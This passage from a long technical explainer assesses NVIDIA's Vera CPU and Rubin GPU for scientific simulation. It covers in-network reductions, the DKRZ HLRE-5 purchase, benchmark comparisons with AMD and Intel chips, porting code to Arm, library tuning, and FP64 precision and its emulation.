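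The largest Quantum-X800 switches have 144 ports, so a network with one port for each of 192 CPUs needs at least two levels of switches. A subtotal then crosses two cables on the way up, and the total crosses two on the way down. If this round trip takes about as long as two ordinary messages, the sum takes 3 microseconds, a quarter of the time eight rounds would take. Adding processors has little effect on this time until the network needs a third level.

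SHARP also gives the CPUs less to do. After a CPU sends its subtotal, it does nothing more for the sum until the answer arrives. In the eight rounds of swaps, each CPU has to receive and add a number before it can start the next round, so a brief interruption at one CPU can delay many others.

NVIDIA says that SHARP shortens simulations by "reducing the time processors spend coordinating their work". In the weather example, it would save 9 microseconds out of 759, or about 1%. Some ocean models would gain far more, because they calculate the height of the sea surface by refining a guess many times in each time step, and each refinement may need two global sums. With 100 refinements, the sums would take 2.4 milliseconds per time step if each sum took eight rounds, but 0.6 milliseconds if the switches did the adding.

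SHARP can also find the largest or smallest of a set of numbers, such as the strongest wind, which a model might use to set a safe time step. It doesn't speed up the boundary exchange, because those values go from one processor to another and don't need to be combined. It also doesn't shorten the time other CPUs spend waiting for one with too much work.

SHARP also works in clusters of x86 servers. Mellanox, a networking company that NVIDIA bought in 2020, developed it years before Vera existed. A laboratory comparing Vera with an AMD or Intel machine on the same network should expect similar savings on global sums from both.

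### The German climate computer HLRE-5

DKRZ, which NVIDIA named as a Vera customer when it announced the rack, appears to have ordered a different machine with the same chip rather than the rack itself. Bull, a French supercomputer maker, has the contract, which became public on October 26 in the press release *BULL liefert neues HPC-System für die Klimaforschung am DKRZ* (2026).

ServerNews' *В Германии появится суперкомпьютер на базе NVIDIA GB200 Grace Blackwell* (2026) reports that Bull will build HLRE-5 on its own liquid-cooled platform, the BullSequana XH3500. The network will use Quantum-2 InfiniBand, the generation before Quantum-X800, with links of up to 400 gigabits per second. One part of the machine will consist of Vera CPUs. The other will do most of the AI work using NVIDIA's GB200, which combines Grace CPUs with GPUs from the generation before Rubin.

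HLRE-5 will cost €40 million, including five years of maintenance, and should start operating in 2028. The Helmholtz Association, the Max Planck Society and the city of Hamburg are paying for it, with support from the federal research ministry. It will have 60 petabytes of main storage and a faster flash tier of 500 terabytes. According to ServerNews, it will be able to run two global climate simulations at once at a resolution of 5 kilometers, the same cell width as in the example above.

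In a July 2025 tender notice, *Beschaffung eines Hochleistungsrechners (HLRE-5)* (2025), DKRZ asked for an energy-efficient machine with both CPUs and GPUs, preferably with a theoretical peak above the current system's 17 petaflops (17 million billion operations per second). But it planned to judge performance with a set of typical climate-modeling programs, and it gave quality 70 points out of 100 and price 30. Such tests favor a chip with high memory bandwidth more than a comparison of peak arithmetic would. DKRZ planned a first installation in 2027, user access by early 2028 at the latest, and an expansion later that year.

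The center has practical reasons to care about energy. Bockelmann (2021) explained in the slides *DKRZ site news* that its location in the middle of Hamburg limited its power supply to 4 megawatts. The building had also reached its limits for cooling and floor weight. ServerNews lists energy efficiency as an advantage of the planned configuration.

DKRZ's current machine, Levante, shows how much memory bandwidth per CPU has grown since 2021. According to Bockelmann's slides, it has about 2,800 CPU nodes, each with 128 AMD cores on two chips. idw, a German science news service, reported that the full system was planned to have roughly 3,000 nodes and 800 terabytes of memory. Each AMD chip has a peak memory bandwidth of 205 gigabytes per second, so one Vera matches six of them, or three nodes. Matching the bandwidth of all 2,800 nodes would take about 930 Veras, slightly fewer than five of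 NVIDIA's racks would hold.

The six AMD chips are rated at 280 watts each, or 1,680 watts in total, while one Vera is rated at no more than 450 watts. Much of that difference comes from five years of progress in chipmaking and memory, and a new x86 machine would also use far less energy than Levante for the same work.

Many of DKRZ's users run ICON, a weather and climate model that the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology developed with other institutions. ICON divides the globe into triangles and looks up each cell's neighbors in a list. Vera's graph prefetcher can detect this indirect pattern of memory reads, although that doesn't show how much faster ICON will run. ICON's developers have already moved much of the atmosphere code to GPUs, so a machine with both CPUs and GPUs is a reasonable fit.

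The move from x86 to Arm should also be easier at DKRZ than at many other centers. TOP500's *Levante GPU extension* lists an addition to the machine, installed in 2025, that pairs Grace CPUs with GPUs, so the center's programmers have already had to compile software for Arm.

### Where to get Vera

HPE, one of the four companies due to sell the 192-CPU rack from early 2027, will also offer Vera in its own Cray GX5000 supercomputer. The CPUs will sit on a compute blade, a removable board similar to a tray, which holds up to 16 Veras and connects to Quantum-X800 InfiniBand. HPE (2026) said in March that it was the first company to offer a Vera blade. The blade is due in 2027, according to Fritts's *HPE Cray GX5000 and AI Factory Get NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*.

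HPE will build three Cray supercomputers, called Mission, Vision and Veritas, for Los Alamos National Laboratory, using Vera chips and Quantum-X800 networking. Mission's 2,300 standalone Vera CPUs would fill 12 of NVIDIA's racks.

Customers who need only one or two servers have alternatives to the rack. In June, HPE announced the ProLiant Compute DL394 Gen12, a conventional server with Vera, for release in the fall. HPE vice president John Carter said its price would be competitive with standard x86 servers but gave no figure (Burke, 2026, *HPE's Big Nvidia Vera CPU Bet*).

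Memory prices were already rising then, which matters a lot for a rack with 300 terabytes of memory. Chris Marriott, an NVIDIA vice president, told Burke that the company saw no uncertainty in Vera's memory supply and that the main short-term risk was demand for CPUs. When asked in effect whether a customer could buy 1,000 of them on any given day, he said only, "We hope that to be the case."

Renting is the quickest way for a research group to try the chip. Vera has been generally available on Oracle's cloud since late October (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*). A group can recompile its code there and measure how it runs on one chip before deciding whether to buy. Predicting the code's speed on a full rack would take further tests on many connected servers, because a one-chip test doesn't include the exchange of boundary values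 between chips.

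## How fast Vera runs scientific programs

When NVIDIA announced the SC26 rack, it said that in its own tests Vera had delivered 1.9 times the performance of x86 CPUs and 2.4 times the performance per watt. The tests used OpenFOAM, free software for calculating how air and liquids flow. 24/7 Wall St. described the competing hardware only as "existing solutions" and did not say which x86 chip NVIDIA chose.

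The figure of 1.9 is close to the factor of 2 expected from memory bandwidth alone. OpenFOAM is memory-bound on a single chip, and Vera's peak bandwidth is twice that of an x86 chip with 12 ordinary DDR5 modules.

The two figures together also imply how much power each side used. Performance per watt is performance divided by power, so:

Vera's power ÷ x86 power = 1.9 ÷ 2.4 = 0.79

The largest x86 chips are rated for more power than Vera, but not by that much. AMD's EPYC 9755 and Intel's Xeon 6980P each have 128 cores and a 500-watt rating. Vera's highest setting is 450 watts, or 0.90 times as much. With NVIDIA's figures for memory added, about 30 watts for Vera and 100 for DDR5, the totals are 480 and 600 watts, a ratio of 0.80. The efficiency claim would therefore fit a comparison with a 500-watt chip if the comparison includes both processor and memory power. With processor power alone,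 the same speed would give 2.1 times the performance per watt, close to the "2x" in the headline of NVIDIA's press release.

### Tests on two-processor servers

Phoronix, a website that tests hardware under Linux, ran a wider range of HPC programs in October 2026. ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026) lists the four servers in the test, each with two processors and 1.5 terabytes of memory. The bandwidth in the table is the theoretical peak for both processors together, calculated from the number and speed of the memory modules.

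| Processors | Cores | Highest clock speed | Peak memory bandwidth | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × NVIDIA Vera | 176 | 3.2–3.3 GHz | 2,458 GB/s | 842 W |
| 2 × AMD EPYC 9575F | 128 | 5.0 GHz | 1,229 GB/s | slightly more than Vera |
| 2 × AMD EPYC 9755 | 256 | 4.3 GHz | 1,229 GB/s | about the same as Vera |
| 2 × Intel Xeon 6980P | 256 | 3.9 GHz | 1,690 GB/s | nearly 1,000 W |

Vera had the best overall score, even though it had the lowest clock speed and two of the three rival servers had 80 more cores. The score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the results of n programs and takes the nth root. Doubling the speed of one program therefore raises the score by the same factor, whichever program it is.

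Vera did best in programs that need a lot of memory bandwidth. But AMD's chips were still faster in some programs, according to TweakPC's *NVIDIA*. In OpenFOAM, the program NVIDIA based its own claim on, the ranking depended on the data set. Vera could beat the Xeon, but it beat the EPYC chips only in some cases.

One likely reason is cache size. Two EPYC 9755s have a gigabyte of level 3 cache between them, while two Veras have 328 megabytes. As a rule of thumb, OpenFOAM needs about a gigabyte of memory per million cells. A grid of several hundred thousand cells could fit mostly in the AMD chips' caches but not in Vera's, so main memory would no longer limit the AMD server. A grid of 50 million cells would overflow the caches of both servers. NVIDIA's factor of 1.9 is a reasonable guide to Vera's advantage over x86 chips with ordinary DDR5 on large OpenFOAM problems, but not on small grids.

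The power readings also support NVIDIA's efficiency claim less than its speed claim. Two EPYC 9755s used about as much power as two Veras, so Vera's lead over them in performance per watt roughly equaled its lead in speed. To match NVIDIA's efficiency figure, Vera would have had to run 2.4 times as fast as the EPYCs. Against the Xeons, the difference in power adds less than 20% to any lead Vera had in speed. TweakPC reports that Vera beat the Intel and AMD servers in performance per watt in several measurements, but not all.

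These readings cover the processors, while a meter at the wall socket would also include memory, fans and losses in the power supply. Suppose the processors in a Vera server and an AMD server both use 842 watts, and fans and other parts add 200 watts to each. If memory uses 60 watts in the Vera server and 200 in the AMD one, the totals are 1,102 and 1,242 watts. The AMD server uses 13% more power at the wall, although the processor readings are equal. The gap would be smaller if Vera's reading already includes some of its memory. The two Veras peaked at 1,044 watts, above their combined limit of 900, which might mean the reading includes some memory or might just be a short burst.

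Phoronix had already tested Vera in the spring. In *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks*, Larabel (2026) found it more competitive with Intel and AMD than any earlier Arm chip he had tried. Vera averaged 10% faster than the EPYC 9575F and 55% faster than the Xeon 6980P, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*. But the test had no efficiency figures, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera CPU tested in common Linux benchmarks* called it "carefully curated". It consisted largely of tasks such as compiling code, compressing files, encoding video and running databases, so the October test is the better guide for a laboratory that runs simulations.

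On October 30, Tom's Hardware published *Benchmarking Nvidia's Vera CPU for the data center*, which compares Vera with AMD's Turin and Intel's Granite Rapids-AP, the chip families that include the EPYC and Xeon models above. The tests cover HPC, SPEC CPU, Python, Java, databases, compression and rendering. Tom's Hardware found that Vera had "unmatched memory bandwidth" and the best Python performance of the group. Two days earlier, Roach had reported a "massive" bandwidth lead for Vera over a server with two Intel Xeon 6 chips. The bandwidth result matters more for simulation, because scientists often use Python to prepare and analyze their runs but leave the heavy calculation to compiled code.

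### Single chips and six scientific programs

The Bristol study gives the most detail on why Vera is faster in some programs and slower in others. Moore and colleagues used the same compiler, GCC 15.3.0, on Vera, Grace, AMD's Turin and Intel's Granite Rapids. They ran small programs that each isolate one kind of work, then six packages that British scientists use heavily.

The researchers tested an air-cooled engineering sample of Vera with a power cap equivalent to 450 watts. NVIDIA supplied the sample and hosted them at its headquarters, but they published their scripts so that others can repeat the work. They did not measure energy use. They ran each of the six packages only once in each configuration, so differences of a few percent may be due to chance.

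The table gives Vera's speed relative to Grace for five of the packages. Where the study reports results for both one and two threads per core, the table uses the faster one.

| Program | What it calculates | Vera's speed (Grace = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFOAM | Flow of air and liquids | 2.20 |
| WRF | Regional weather | 2.07 |
| NAMD | Motion of atoms in large molecules | 1.88 |
| CP2K | Forces between atoms in a mineral | 1.68 |
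| CASTEP | Properties of materials, from quantum mechanics | 1.43 |

Vera was clearly slower than the Intel chip in two programs, CASTEP and GROMACS, both of which spend most of their time on arithmetic. CASTEP was Vera's weakest result in the table. The Intel chip ran CASTEP 2.34 times as fast as Grace, which makes it 64% faster than Vera, and the AMD chip was 14% faster than Vera. In GROMACS, a molecular dynamics program, the Intel chip was 65% faster than Vera.

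In CP2K, Vera was 31% faster than the Intel chip and 63% faster than the AMD chip. This comparison covers only the force calculation. Writing data to disk took 62% of the test case's running time, so comparing total times would have mostly measured storage speed.

Across all six packages, Vera averaged 1.89 times the speed of Grace, and the Intel chip averaged 1.72 times. Vera was about 10% faster than the Intel chip overall, a much smaller lead than it had in OpenFOAM or in memory bandwidth. This average depends heavily on which programs are included. Without GROMACS and CASTEP, Vera would have been well ahead, but a center whose users mainly run those two would do better with the Intel chip.

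### How far bandwidth explains the results

Vera's measured memory bandwidth was 2.42 times Grace's, so a program limited only by bandwidth would run 2.42 times as fast on Vera. OpenFOAM came close to that speedup, as did MG, which ran 2.52 times as fast. MG is one of the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, a set of small test programs based on fluid dynamics. CloverLeaf, a simplified program for simulating compressible gases on a grid, ran 2.76 times as fast. Bandwidth alone can't explain speedups above 2.42. Vera also has 22% more cores and larger caches, either of which could have contributed.

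Like the triad, programs whose speed depends this closely on memory bandwidth don't need all of Vera's cores. Moore and colleagues measured 725 gigabytes per second with 12 cores, two-thirds of what all 88 achieved. The speed of CloverLeaf and TeaLeaf, a similar program that simulates the spread of heat, leveled off long before all the cores were in use. A laboratory that runs only such programs would be paying for many cores that add little speed.

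Weather models have a more mixed pattern. The WRF test simulated the continental United States on a 12-kilometer grid for 600 time steps. In 57 of them, the model also calculated how sunlight and heat radiation pass through the air. Each of these steps took about nine times as long as an ordinary one, so they made up nearly half of the total time:

57 × 9 ÷ (57 × 9 + 543) = 0.49

With one thread per core, Vera was 2.05 times as fast as Grace on the ordinary steps but only 1.78 times as fast on the radiation steps, which need more arithmetic. The Intel chip ran the ordinary steps 1.77 times as fast as Grace with only 1.23 times the bandwidth, so memory bandwidth isn't the only limit even on those steps. Climate models like those at DKRZ also combine air flow with radiation, so Vera's bandwidth will probably help during only part of their running time.

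Some programs wait for memory without using much of its bandwidth. Neutral, another Bristol test program, follows neutrons through a material as they scatter at random. For each neutron, the program reads a small piece of data from an unpredictable place in memory, so a core spends much of its time waiting. With one thread per core, Vera completed only 1.17 instructions per cycle. A second thread raised this to 2.31, and the program ran 1.91 times as fast.

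The second thread can also slow a program down. In FT, a NAS program that calculates Fourier transforms (which break a signal down into waves), it cut the speed to 0.61 times that of one thread, because the two threads competed for the same cache and more of their data had to come from main memory. After FT was changed to work in smaller blocks, the second thread gave a 13% gain. Across the scientific packages, running two threads per core gave Vera an average gain of 11%. Intel's Hyper-Threading gave about 5% in the packages where it helped.

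Vera's narrow vectors slow it down on programs dominated by arithmetic. The clearest case is miniBUDE, a small version of a program that predicts how a drug molecule fits against a protein. It keeps nearly all its data in the level 1 cache, so bandwidth hardly matters, and the AMD chip ran it 2.38 times as fast as Vera.

The processors' internal counters show where that factor comes from. Vera's vectors are a quarter as wide as AMD's, and each Vera core needed 3.91 times as many instructions. Vera made up part of this by completing 1.81 times as many instructions per cycle, leaving:

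3.91 ÷ 1.81 = 2.16 times as many cycles per core

A clock speed about 10% higher on the AMD chip would account for the rest. In miniBUDE, Vera completed far more instructions per cycle than the AMD chip but took more than twice as long, because each instruction did less work. This is a reason for caution about NVIDIA's own figures for Vera's instructions or operations per cycle. ServeTheHome notes that NVIDIA claims increases of 2.3 to 4.3 times in one such measure.

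Vera beat both x86 chips in eight of the nine NAS programs on large problems. The AMD chip ran the ninth, CG, 1.22 times as fast as Vera. CG solves equations on an irregular grid. Programs use virtual memory addresses, which the processor has to translate into physical locations, and each core keeps recent translations in a small table. For each operation in CG, Vera failed to find the translation in its table 94.5 times as often as the AMD chip. It then had to look up the location before it could request the data. On a smaller CG problem, Vera was faster than the AMD chip.

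Vera's win on EP, another NAS program, is little evidence of better hardware until someone explains why the x86 chips were partly idle. EP is meant to measure arithmetic and should suit those chips' wide vectors, but both lost to Vera and even to Grace. The counters showed the Intel chip only 53% busy and the AMD chip 61% busy, against 99% for Vera, and the researchers couldn't find the cause.

### Moving a program from x86 to Arm

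All these comparisons assume that a program already runs on Arm. Programs compiled for other architectures must be recompiled. GCC's `-mcpu=olympus` option tunes the code for Vera's core and lets the compiler use the instructions that core supports.

Every library a program uses also needs an Arm version. Most open-source libraries have one, but a commercial package available only as an x86 binary can't run on Vera until its vendor releases an Arm version. According to NVIDIA, Vera runs existing Armv9.2 software, libraries and operating systems. A group that already has programs for a compatible Arm server can therefore start without recompiling, although recompiling for Vera's Olympus cores may make the programs faster.

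Some programs contain code written for one kind of processor. This code may call x86 vector instructions directly for speed, and those instructions don't exist on Arm. GROMACS has separate hand-written code for different processors, including versions for two kinds of Arm vector instructions, NEON and SVE (Scalable Vector Extension). NEON always works on 128 bits, while SVE code can adapt to the chip's vector length. Moore and colleagues got better GROMACS results on Vera with the older NEON than with SVE. Vera's SVE vectors are also 128 bits long.

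Multithreaded programs can also have errors that appear only on Arm. Suppose one thread stores a result and then sets a flag to show it is ready. On x86, another thread that reads the set flag will then also read the new result. An Arm core may make the two changes visible in the other order unless the program explicitly enforces the order. A program that doesn't may have worked on x86 for years and then occasionally read an old value on Vera.

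Finally, scientists have to check the results, since a different compiler or library may add numbers in a different order. 64-bit numbers have only about 16 digits, so the order can change the sum. For example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. In a weather model, a difference in the last digit grows until the forecasts no longer match day by day. Climate scientists therefore compare averages and variability over many runs, and this can take longer than compiling the program.

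### Compilers, libraries and the 39% figure

The 39% that NVIDIA claimed at SC26 for tuning software, as Shilov reported, is the largest gain, and most programs should expect less.

Matrix multiplication is one source of such gains. The Bristol team found that most of CASTEP's work was in `zgemm`, a library routine that multiplies matrices of complex numbers. They used the open-source library OpenBLAS on all four chips. Its Arm routines were written for other cores because Vera was too new to have its own.

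A fast routine of this kind keeps many running totals in the core's registers, and Vera needs 24 of them to keep its six vector pipes busy. Grace has four pipes and, if its multiply-adds also take four cycles, needs only 16. A routine with 16 totals would suit Grace but use at most 16 ÷ 24, or 67%, of Vera's multiply-add capacity. Rewriting it for 24 totals could make it up to 50% faster on Vera, with no change to CASTEP itself. Tuned libraries also divide large matrices into blocks that fit a particular chip's caches.

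NVIDIA, AMD and Intel each offer tuned libraries for this work. Moore and colleagues used the same open-source software on every chip to keep differences between the vendors' libraries out of the comparison. But a laboratory would normally use the best library for its chip, so its results could differ from theirs in either direction. Moore and colleagues expect their figures to understate Vera's speed in programs like CASTEP.

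The x86 chips were not fully tuned either. The Intel chip performed poorly in miniBUDE because the compiler used 256-bit vectors, half the width the chip supports. When the team built the six scientific packages, their build tool didn't recognize the Intel chip and used the settings for an older generation.

Even the full 39% speedup would not have reversed Vera's losses in the Bristol study. The Intel chip's lead would shrink from 65% to 19% in GROMACS (1.65 ÷ 1.39 = 1.19) and from 64% to 18% in CASTEP. Better code would probably not change Vera's lead in memory-bound programs much, because Vera already reaches 89% of its theoretical bandwidth. A program that moves more data than it needs to could still gain from being rewritten to move less.

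AMD's chips gain from tuning too. In July, NVIDIA published estimates for the integer part of SPEC CPU 2026, which runs programs such as compilers rather than simulations. The estimates put Vera 3% ahead, with 925 points to the EPYC 9755's 898. But ServeTheHome points out that the same AMD chip has published results above 1,000 when the tests are built with AMD's compiler, which would put it at least 8% ahead of Vera.

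### Which x86 chip to compare with

In the same SPEC results, AMD's Turin models with more, smaller cores score above 1,200, about 30% more than Vera. Roach (2026), in *AMD exec was ‘very happy’ to see Nvidia‘s Vera performance results*, quoted an AMD executive as saying, "I actually thought we were beating them by smaller numbers." The remark is fair for integer programs that can use many cores, but it doesn't address the results for memory-bound simulations, where Vera has its clearest advantage.

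That advantage also depends on the chip Vera is compared with. In the Bristol study, Vera had 1.97 times the measured bandwidth of the Intel chip and 3.28 times that of the AMD chip. According to the study, these results apply only to those two models. The Xeon 6980P in Phoronix's test used MRDIMM, a faster type of memory module. Vera's theoretical bandwidth was 1.45 times that of the Xeon, compared with twice when the Intel chip uses ordinary DDR5. Vera's OpenFOAM speedup over an Intel chip with the fastest memory is therefore likely to be smaller than NVIDIA's figure of 1.9 times, even on a large grid.

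Vera's gains are larger in comparisons with older machines. NVIDIA reports that Los Alamos ran Branson, a program that simulates heat transfer by following random particles, more than three times as fast on Vera as on the CPUs of its Crossroads supercomputer. Crossroads uses 56-core Intel chips from 2023. Vera has 57% more cores, so a threefold gain per chip is a gain of about 1.9 times per core. The threefold figure is useful to Los Alamos for estimating what it would gain by replacing Crossroads, but it doesn't show how Vera compares with an x86 chip the laboratory could buy today.

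NVIDIA also compares how much each chip speeds up when a program uses more cores. A program that ranks web pages by their links ran 29.3 times as fast on 32 Vera cores as on one, while an AMD chip sped up only a little over 10 times with 32 cores. This suggests that Vera's memory and on-chip network handle many cores following scattered links at once much better. But each speedup is relative to a single core of the same chip, so the comparison doesn't measure which chip is faster. If one AMD core were twice as fast as one Vera core, for instance, Vera would be about 1.5 times as fast with 32 cores, rather than nearly three times.

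*Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds* (Coutand, 2026) reports that Vera runs 1.6 times as many AI agents per watt as the fastest x86 CPU. The post also claims "leading energy efficiency" compared with the most energy-efficient x86 CPU, but gives no ratio.

Price could change the ranking too. If a Vera server cost 30% more than an x86 server and ran a laboratory's programs 10% faster, the x86 server would do more work per dollar of purchase price. Vera would be the better buy at that price if it ran the programs twice as fast, as it does with some memory-bound programs.

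These tests didn't include the strongest rivals for a 2027 purchase. Phoronix tested AMD and Intel chips from the fall of 2024, not Venice, AMD's next generation of server CPUs. AMD said in 2025 that Venice would have up to 256 cores and 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth per processor. That is a third more bandwidth than Vera has, so a purely memory-bound program could run faster on Venice if it achieves a similar share of peak bandwidth on both chips. Vera would still have about twice as much bandwidth per core as the 256-core model. Moore and colleagues say future tests should compare Vera with Venice and Intel's Diamond Rapids.

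## The current Rubin GPU and double-precision arithmetic

The 2026 Rubin GPU, in the same product family, is another option for programs that already run on GPUs. NVIDIA designed it mainly for AI. How well it suits a simulation depends on how much 64-bit arithmetic the program does and what kind.

Rubin has two large dies in one package. Together they contain 224 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks into which NVIDIA groups a GPU's cores. NVIDIA's architecture post gives the number of SMs but not of cores. TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026) reports 28,672 CUDA cores (NVIDIA's name for its general-purpose GPU cores), or 128 per SM. That fits NVIDIA's figure of 130 trillion 32-bit operations per second if each core does two operations per cycle at about 2.3 gigahertz. Each SM also has four Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices and do most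 of the computation in AI.

The GPU has up to 288 GB of HBM4, memory made of stacked chips placed next to the processor. NVIDIA's June datasheet lists a bandwidth of up to 22 TB/s, but in late October the company's product page for its 72-GPU rack listed 19.2 TB/s, 13% less. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had reported that memory suppliers were struggling to reach NVIDIA's target and that the first shipments would probably be closer to 20 TB/s. A buyer should ask which figure applies to the system on offer.

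The documents also differ on the speed of NVLink 6, the link between GPUs. The datasheet and the architecture post give 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU, while the October page gives 3 terabytes. Both figures combine the two directions, so the higher one amounts to 1.8 terabytes per second in each direction. Both are in bytes, whereas manufacturers quote InfiniBand speeds in bits.

A program on the GPU can also read Vera's memory over NVLink-C2C, at up to 900 gigabytes per second, without copying the data first. This helps when a simulation's grid doesn't fit in the GPU's own memory, but it is much slower than reading from HBM4. Reading 288 GB takes about 320 milliseconds from Vera, compared with about 13 milliseconds from HBM4 at full speed.

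### Why simulations use 64-bit numbers

A 64-bit floating-point number (FP64, or double precision) holds about 16 significant digits, and a 32-bit one (FP32) holds about seven. Seven digits are enough for most measurements, but a simulation needs more because small rounding errors can build up as the result of each step feeds into the next.

A clock shows the effect. Suppose a program keeps time by adding 0.1 seconds at every step.

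| Steps | Correct time (s) | 32-bit clock (s) | Error of 64-bit clock (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 999.9 | 0.0000000002 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 9,998.6 | 0.00000002 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,958.3 | 0.000001 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,087,937 | 0.0002 |

As the total grows, fewer digits remain for the fraction. Between 65,536 and 131,072, neighboring 32-bit numbers are 1/128 apart. The clock can't advance by exactly 0.1, so it advances by 13/128, or about 0.1016. The error has the same sign at every step in that range, so it accumulates. At 2,097,152 seconds, or about 24 days, the 32-bit clock stops, because neighboring numbers are then a quarter of a second apart and adding 0.1 rounds back to the same value.

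A programmer can avoid this problem by counting steps as whole numbers. But the same problem occurs when a model adds a tiny change in temperature to a large temperature, or adds up the mass of a billion cells. Some parts of a program work well with 32-bit numbers, and scientists have to test to find out which. For instance, the weather forecasting library ecTrans can do matrix products in FP32.

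AI models need far less precision. A neural network adds up thousands of products of inputs and weights, and the weights are estimates learned from noisy data. Rounding one weight from 0.73 to 0.75 makes little difference because many such errors partly cancel, and training can compensate for some of the rest. AI models therefore often use 16, 8 or even 4 bits per number.

Short numbers also need much smaller circuits. The size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits. FP64 has 53 significant bits and a common 8-bit format (FP8) has four, so an FP64 multiplier is on the order of 175 times as large (53² ÷ 4²). Rubin can do 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second in AI training but only 33 trillion native FP64 operations per second (those its circuits carry out directly).

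### Rubin beside other GPUs

The next table compares GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD. A teraflops is a trillion operations per second. The last column is native FP64 speed divided by memory bandwidth. A program that does fewer operations per byte than this ratio is memory-bound on that chip.

| GPU | Native FP64 (teraflops) | Emulated FP64 matrix products (teraflops) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
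|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (Hopper) | 34 | – | 3.35 | 10 |
| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | 40 | 150 | 8 | 5 |
| NVIDIA B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 1.3 | – | 8 | 0.16 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 | 200 | 22 | 1.5 |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | – | 8 | 10 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | – | 23.3 | 0.2 |
| AMD MI430X (due 2027) | 288 | – | 23.3 | 12 |

The H100 also reaches 67 teraflops on matrix products because its Tensor Cores support FP64 directly. According to The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision*, the general FP64 speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose more than eightfold between 2012 and 2020. It rose again with Hopper but has hardly changed since, and Rubin is slightly slower than the B200.

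AMD now sells separate chips for the two markets. The MI455X is for AI and has even less native FP64 than Rubin, while the MI430X is for HPC. In May, AMD (2026) projected more than 200 FP64 teraflops for the MI430X. By July the projection was 288 teraflops, and the chip had 432 GB of memory, according to GamesBeat's *AMD unveils Instinct MI430X GPU for AI supercomputing*. AMD advertises the MI430X as having 8.7 times Rubin's hardware FP64 speed. The ratio of peak speeds is correct, but the MI430X figure is still a projection and the comparison leaves out emulation. For large matrix products, Rubin's emulated speed would reduce the lead to 1.4 times.

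NVIDIA justifies limiting native FP64 by arguing that programs not dominated by matrix products usually wait for data, so a GPU needs only enough FP64 units to keep up with its memory, and additional units would sit idle.

Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) reply in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* that whether memory or arithmetic limits a program depends on the chip. The six AMD engineers measured 131 kernels, the pieces of a program that run on a GPU, from 11 applications and benchmarks. Most were limited by memory on AMD's current GPUs, but about 50 do more than 1.5 operations per byte and would be limited by arithmetic on Rubin. On AMD's own MI455X, about 100 would be limited by arithmetic.

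A kernel that crosses this line isn't necessarily slower than before. The roofline rule gives these limits, in teraflops, for programs that don't use emulation:

| Operations per byte | B200 | Rubin | MI430X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (the temperature update) | 1.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 33 | 47 |
| 4 | 32 | 33 | 93 |
| 10 | 40 | 33 | 233 |

The temperature update benefits fully from Rubin's faster memory and would run only 6% faster on the MI430X. At two operations per byte, arithmetic limits Rubin's speed, but Rubin is still twice as fast as the B200. At four operations per byte, Rubin is only slightly faster than the B200. If the MI430X meets its specifications, it would be much faster than Rubin in programs that do a lot of arithmetic on each number.

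NVIDIA's projections suggest that bandwidth matters a lot. The June datasheet compares four Rubin GPUs with four of NVIDIA's older Grace Hopper chips, which have about the same native FP64 speed per GPU. It projects that Rubin will deliver three to four times the performance in two fluid dynamics programs and two seismic imaging methods. But it assumes 1,800 watts per GPU for Rubin and 700 for Grace Hopper, so performance per watt would be only 1.2 to 1.6 times as high. Seismic imaging often uses 32-bit numbers, so the two seismic results may reveal little about FP64.

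### Building a 64-bit product from small pieces

Emulation uses software to build FP64 matrix products from many low-precision ones. The main method, the Ozaki scheme (named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki), splits each number into slices short enough for low-precision units to multiply exactly, then adds the resulting products.

Suppose the hardware can multiply only two-digit numbers, and a program needs 1234 × 5678 + 4321 × 2109, which could be one entry of a matrix product. Each number splits into a high slice and a low slice, so 1234 becomes 12 and 34. The hardware then does the calculation once for each pairing of slices:

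| Slices | Calculation | Scale | Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| High × high | 12 × 56 + 43 × 21 = 1,575 | 10,000 | 15,750,000 |
| High × low | 12 × 78 + 43 × 9 = 1,323 | 100 | 132,300 |
| Low × high | 34 × 56 + 21 × 21 = 2,345 | 100 | 234,500 |
| Low × low | 34 × 78 + 21 × 9 = 2,841 | 1 | 2,841 |

The parts add up to 16,119,641, the exact answer. In a full matrix product, the high slices of all the entries form one matrix and the low slices another. Each row of the table then becomes a separate matrix product, the operation Tensor Cores do best. Leaving out the last row would change the total by less than 0.02%, so the software can skip pairings that are too small to matter at the required precision.

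*Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025), by Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues at NVIDIA, splits each FP64 number into 8-bit integer slices. FP64's 53 bits need eight slices if every slice stores a sign, but only seven if the sign is stored once. If the least significant pairings of slices are skipped, eight slices need 36 matrix products and seven need 28, so storing the sign once saves 22% of the work.

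A newer version, Ozaki II, uses remainders. To multiply 12 by 13, it could divide each number by 5, 6 and 7, leaving remainders of 2, 0 and 5 for 12, and 3, 1 and 6 for 13. Multiplying the matching remainders and dividing by 5, 6 and 7 again leaves 1, 0 and 2. The only whole number below 5 × 6 × 7 = 210 with those remainders is 156, the correct product. With 8-bit integers, FP64 accuracy takes 15 or 16 divisors and one matrix product for each, so 16 products can replace 28.

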